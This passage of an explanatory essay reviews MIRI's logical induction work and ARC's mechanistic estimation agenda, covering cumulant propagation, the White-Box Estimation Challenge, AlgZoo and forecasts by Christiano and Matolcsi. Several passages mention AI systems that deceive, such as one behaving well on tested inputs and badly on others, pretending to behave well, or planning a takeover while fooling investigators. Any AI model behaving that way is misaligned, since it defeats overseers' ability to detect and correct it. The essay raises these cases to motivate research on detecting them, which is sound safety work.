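Suppose $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\varphi_3,\dots$ are all theorems of the same easily recognized kind, but their proofs get longer very quickly. If the market kept pricing each new one at 0.60, a trader that had spotted the pattern could buy a share every time and eventually make 0.40 on each. To keep its possible losses bounded, it could wait for some shares to pay out before buying more. Its winnings would have no limit, so a logical inductor can't keep making this mistake, and its price $P_n$ on day $n$ must satisfy

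$$P_n(\varphi_n)\to1$$

It therefore learns to price these theorems near 1 long before anyone has proved them. For distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1 if no fast trader can find a better pattern. The price of a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute, such as Gödel's $G$, ends up strictly between 0 and 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that does all this, so they solved the base case. The algorithm has to find prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, and the algorithm finds them by trying one list of prices after another. With only 20 sentences and prices in whole hundredths, there are $101^{20}$ lists, or about $10^{40}$. The number of traders the algorithm must simulate also grows every day.

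A faster search would not make the logical induction algorithm practical, because its guarantees apply only in the long run. A logical inductor would still be one if its first billion days of prices were replaced with random numbers, so a user couldn't know whether to trust the prices on any particular day.

### MIRI's own verdicts

In 2018 MIRI announced that much of its effort since the previous year had gone into new research directions, and that it would keep most of the results private. In December 2020 it said in a strategy statement that this newer work had largely failed. Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in the work to make it MIRI's main effort. This judgment did not cover the 2014 agenda, and some MIRI researchers continued to work on agent foundations.

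In January 2024, MIRI made a broader statement that alignment research, its own and other people's, had progressed too slowly and was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. It put policy and public communication ahead of research, and its agent foundations team left later that year.

The plan therefore scores as "stalled" as of January 2024. The theory answered part of its original question, but only for reasoners that nobody can build. "Changed the question" would fit the organization, which moved from how to build safe AI to how to stop people from building unsafe AI, but it doesn't fit the theory.

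Ten years is a short time for a theory, and program verification would also have scored as "stalled" after its first ten years. But the realistic case has meanwhile become less like MIRI's base case. Developers now train networks instead of designing an agent's reasoning, so even a perfect theory of how to reason would not directly explain how a particular network reasons.

### ARC's goal

ARC's researchers also want good estimates of mathematical facts that are too hard to calculate exactly. Unlike the estimates from logical induction, theirs have to reach a stated accuracy within a stated amount of computing time. They most want to estimate the probability that an AI system will do something catastrophic.

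Estimating this by running the system on random inputs and counting the catastrophes takes far too long if they are rare. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, from November 2025, gives a simple example of how understanding a system could help. Suppose that an output is catastrophic exactly when three independent conditions are all true, and that each is true one time in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating it by counting catastrophes would take about $10^{18}$ samples, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each one separately, with about three million samples in all.

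ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from reasoning about how the network works and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes $n$ bits as input, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0, but it then outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. The mechanistic estimate would be $100/2^n$, because the analysis gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave the same way. Refusing to extrapolate could be useful because a deceptive AI system might behave well on every input its developers try and badly on others, though it seems perverse for most purposes.

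If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes that there is a reason, and that a short explanation $\pi$ can tell the estimator what it is. This belief is the core of the matching sampling principle. If $M$ is the network and $G$ the estimator, the principle states in its simplest form that some explanation, no longer than a constant times the network's list of weights, gives

$$\big(G-\mathbb E[M(x)]\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]$$

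in about the time it takes to run the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs. That is the accuracy sampling would achieve in the same time. As it stands, the explanation could cheat by simply stating the answer. The full version therefore requires the estimator to answer questions that someone picks at random after the explanation is fixed.

Unlike interpretability researchers, ARC doesn't need people to understand these explanations. Each one can be as large and unreadable as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it. ARC hopes to find them automatically during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

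The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, compares the plan to a proof by induction on the number of training steps. The base case is a network with random weights, and the inductive step would take a good estimate for a network and update it to account for one more step of training.

### Estimates for networks with random weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies the base case of plain layered networks with $n$ neurons in each layer and random weights with variance $2/n$. The task is to estimate one such network's average output over normally distributed inputs. The estimate has to be accurate for that particular network, whereas most infinite-width theory predicts averages over all random networks.

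With one hidden layer, we can do this exactly. If the neurons are ReLUs, neuron $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$ and its outgoing weight is $a_j$, then the total input to that neuron follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is the length $|w_j|$. The average output is therefore

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,\frac{|w_j|}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

and nobody has to run the network at all.

A second hidden layer makes this harder because its neurons receive sums of ReLU outputs. These sums are correlated with one another, and although they are close to a bell curve by the central limit theorem, they don't follow it exactly. Wu and colleagues describe the deviation using cumulants, a series of numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. For an exact bell curve, all cumulants above second order are zero.

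Their method, cumulant propagation, starts with the cumulants of the input and works through the network one layer at a time. The effect of multiplying by the weights is easy to calculate exactly. They expand the ReLU as a series and drop the terms that should be small. If they keep cumulants up to order $K$, the squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$ as the network's width $n$ grows.

Whether a term is small depends partly on whether any neuron appears in it more than once. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about $1/\sqrt n$, so its higher powers vanish quickly in a wide network. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, and neither the variance nor its powers shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore treat terms with repeated neurons separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the width grew.

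For example, suppose the width is $n=1{,}000$ and the target squared error is $\varepsilon^2=10^{-6}$. Sampling needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, or a million, and each input takes about $n^2$ steps per layer, also a million. Cumulant propagation can reach this accuracy by tracking only means and covariances. Its main work is multiplying $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrices, which takes about $n^3$ steps.

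| Method | Order of running time | Steps in this example, before constants and depth |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Cumulant propagation | $n/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^9$ |

Wu and colleagues proved the faster running time for a fixed number of layers, for neurons whose nonlinear function is a polynomial, and for targets of about $1/n^2$ or smaller. The example only just meets the last condition, since its $1/n^2$ is exactly $10^{-6}$. They tested ReLUs by experiment.

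In networks with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. These figures are based on counts of arithmetic operations, but the method often took longer to run than sampling because ARC hadn't tried to optimize the code.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that its average output was the probability of crossing a high threshold. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 to within 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event, so sampling couldn't distinguish the probability from zero.

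They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another, without running either on any inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### The limits on depth

The advantage shrinks quickly in deeper networks. With two hidden layers the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With eight, it did worse than sampling once Wu and colleagues tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. They conjecture that the squared error is at most about

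$$c_K\left(\frac Ln\right)^K$$

where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $c_K$ depends only on $K$. At the fourth order, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by 16, while sampling would only take twice as long. Nobody yet knows how to match sampling when the depth grows in proportion to the width.

In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this problem into a public contest. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that even the first step of the plan "remains incomplete" and that the methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants had to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed computing budget, using any method. ARC and its partner AIcrowd, a company that runs such contests, offered $100,000 in prizes.

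According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the main rounds used networks 256 neurons wide with 32 layers, then networks 1,024 neurons wide with 16 layers. Submissions closed on 17 October. The prize ranking depends on a final run on unseen networks, so contestants' scores from the earlier rounds are provisional.

Under those scores, different methods do well at different depths. In the first round, skye_nygaard (*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, 2026) ran every network on the same fixed set of inputs, spread very evenly in all directions, and scored 4.2 times better than the sampling reference. In the second round, 504aldo (*Everything we tried*) used third-order cumulant propagation and was in about tenth place on the public board.

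| Networks | Width | Layers | Depth divided by width | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 2 | 1/128 | Cumulant propagation about 1,000 times better than sampling |
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 1/64 | 10–100 times better |
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Worse than sampling at the fourth order |
| Challenge, first round | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Fixed inputs 4.2 times better than sampling |
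| Challenge, second round | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Third-order cumulant propagation in about tenth place |

The second round used deeper networks than ARC's own main tests but kept the same ratio of depth to width as the four-layer case, so cumulant propagation should have done fairly well. The first round was much less favourable to it. ARC strongly expected the best methods to be mechanistic. The fixed-input method is not mechanistic, because it still relies on the inputs it leaves out behaving like those it tries, so its good score is a reason to doubt that expectation for deep networks.

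### Why training is the hard part

All these estimates rely on random weights to keep the distribution of each layer's values close to a bell curve. Training creates relationships between neurons, except in the lazy limit, where features hardly change.

Suppose two neurons each output +1 or −1 at random, and training has made a third neuron output their product. No two of the three are correlated, so an estimator that tracks only means and covariances would treat them as independent and estimate a 1/8 probability that all three output +1. The true probability is 1/4, because the third neuron is always +1 when the first two are. A third-order cumulant would reveal the connection. But if training had made one neuron the product of nine others, the connection would appear only at the tenth order, and a network with 1,000 neurons has about $2.6\times10^{23}$ groups of ten.

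ARC's inductive step is meant to avoid searching through all of these groups. The estimator would receive "advice", a record of which high-order relationships matter in this network, and another algorithm would update the advice after each training step. The advice could, for example, describe a more structured random distribution of weights, one in which the trained weights would look like a typical sample. ARC doubts that this idea works exactly as stated, and expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case.

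In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, Michael Winer explains why ARC wants to follow the training process instead of analysing the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can quickly learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case, but someone who had followed the training might still be able to describe the structure it produced.

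In 2025, ARC researchers made a start on trained networks by studying ones with a single very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the weights going out of that layer. They worked out what the advice should contain, and believe that an algorithm could learn it during training. To turn the advice into an estimate, they have to add up an infinite series, which is feasible by brute force if the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input. They had partial methods for less extreme cases. But the neurons in these networks keep their random incoming weights, so training doesn't create new features.

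ARC's other successes also involve random components. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) gives methods for random 3-SAT problems and the permanents of random matrices, among other things. Nothing in these problems is learned, so the estimator does not need to be given an explanation.

### AlgZoo

ARC has trouble explaining fully trained networks even when they are tiny. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest that its researchers have studied seriously has 432, and they have not fully explained it.

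The 432-parameter network takes in ten numbers one at a time and outputs which is the second largest. It has 16 neurons, with 16 weights for input, 256 for updating its memory and 160 for choosing an answer. It is right about 95% of the time. ARC would like to derive that figure from the weights at least as efficiently as sampling could estimate it. A commenter on an ARC post claims to have calculated it exactly from the weights but has kept the code private.

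These results are the clearest evidence so far about the generalization step, and they are discouraging. ARC can estimate the behaviour of random networks with hundreds of thousands of weights, but a trained network with only 432 weights is still too hard to estimate. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem about finding structure and using it as advice, and that continued failure "will be a huge red flag".

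### A conjecture that failed

The matching sampling principle has an awkward gap, which is that nobody has defined "mechanistic" formally. ARC therefore looked for an exact property that could stand in for it. After $N$ samples, a sampler's squared error is proportional to $1/N$. If we add up the errors after one sample, two samples and so on, the total

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\dots$$

grows without limit, though slowly. It is still only about 14.4 after a million samples. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator whose total stays finite. Researchers, or AI systems working for them, could then have searched for estimators with that property.

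On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which ARC verified in Lean. The counterexample disproves only a closely related conjecture, but it makes the main one very likely false. The cumulative squared error does have a finite total for several random problems, including random logic puzzles.

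Hilton and colleagues call this a small negative update about ARC's overall agenda. That seems fair, because the plan needs estimators that match sampling, while this conjecture required them to beat it every time. The practical loss may be larger, because AI systems make much faster progress on problems that are stated exactly, and ARC now has less hope of finding a simple, exact statement of its central principle.

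The work had taken about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues think this was a mistake even given what they knew at the time, because they could have predicted that AI would soon be able to settle such a formal question. They have since put more effort into concepts, writing and infrastructure.

### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's replies

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025, and left very sceptical of the overall plan. Paul Christiano, who shaped most of that plan, returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026 and answered the main objections.

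Matolcsi worried most about empirical regularities, facts that a network has learned from its training data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the network explains those events. An explanation of the model must therefore leave some facts unexplained. But if it may also leave unexplained the fact that the model behaves well when asked to, it can't reveal that the model is only pretending. Matolcsi didn't see how ARC could separate the facts an explanation may assume from those it must explain.

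Christiano replied that ARC used to expect some facts about pure computation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, to count as brute facts too, but no longer does. The rules of chess and the players' weights determine how often each player wins, so an explanation has to account for the value of a queen. Only facts about the outside world can go unexplained, and ARC would prefer the simplest sufficient set of them. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should look for something simpler to derive it from.

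Another of Matolcsi's objections concerned capacity allocation, or how the search for explanations should divide its limited computing time. Suppose a model stores the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the connection between them. A search that rewards good explanations might use all that time rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the parts of the model that matter for deception.

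According to Christiano, ARC's newer plan avoids most of this problem. ARC would build one explanation during training rather than search for the best explanation of each behaviour. This explanation would be about as large as the network and would cover all the structure that training has put in the network. The estimator would handle the remaining unstructured details with more computing time. ARC would still have to choose which facts about the world to learn, and Christiano proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the network's loss.

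Matolcsi also asked how an explanation could cover an AI system that uses a search engine or talks to people, since it can't include everything about the internet or human nature. Christiano's answer is again to learn facts from data, such as "this calculator gives correct answers", and then reason from them. He acknowledges that ARC has done little work on this, but thinks that if the plan fails, it will probably fail earlier, on networks in fully defined settings such as board games.

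Matolcsi wrote back that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail. The replies make the plan clearer and answer the worry about where to draw the line better than ARC could in 2025. But they do so by requiring an exhaustive explanation of everything a network has learned, which makes the inductive step even more demanding. Christiano similarly says that the changes move the difficulty to the earlier steps. AlgZoo tests those steps, since its networks have no outside world to learn about.

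Even with a perfect estimator, researchers would have to decide what to estimate. Winer considers the most neglected part of ARC's agenda to be the question of what to align AI systems to. Program verification has the same specification problem. Christiano's partial answer is to estimate things people could check, such as the probability that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong. If a model began to plan a takeover, that probability should rise sharply even though nobody had defined "takeover", unless the model could also fool the investigators.

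### Forecasts

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes ARC's agenda as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so that if gradient descent can produce a network, a similar process can also explain it. He gives the second bet less than even odds.

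Overall, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant. Those goals are to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, to do this for networks trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. Matolcsi reported that ARC's researchers usually gave their plans a 10–20% chance of success, but he thought the true figure was much lower. He considered it more likely that the work would produce some useful technique along the way.

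A 10% chance of success can justify the attempt if the alternatives might fail. Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's work as the most promising backup. In a November interview (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026), he said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

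ARC's plan is too early to score as of December 2026, because its base case is only partly solved. Christiano thinks that if the plan is going to fail, ARC has a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which would be before the end of 2027. He says explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. It is also a good early test, because anyone can download the networks and check the explanation.
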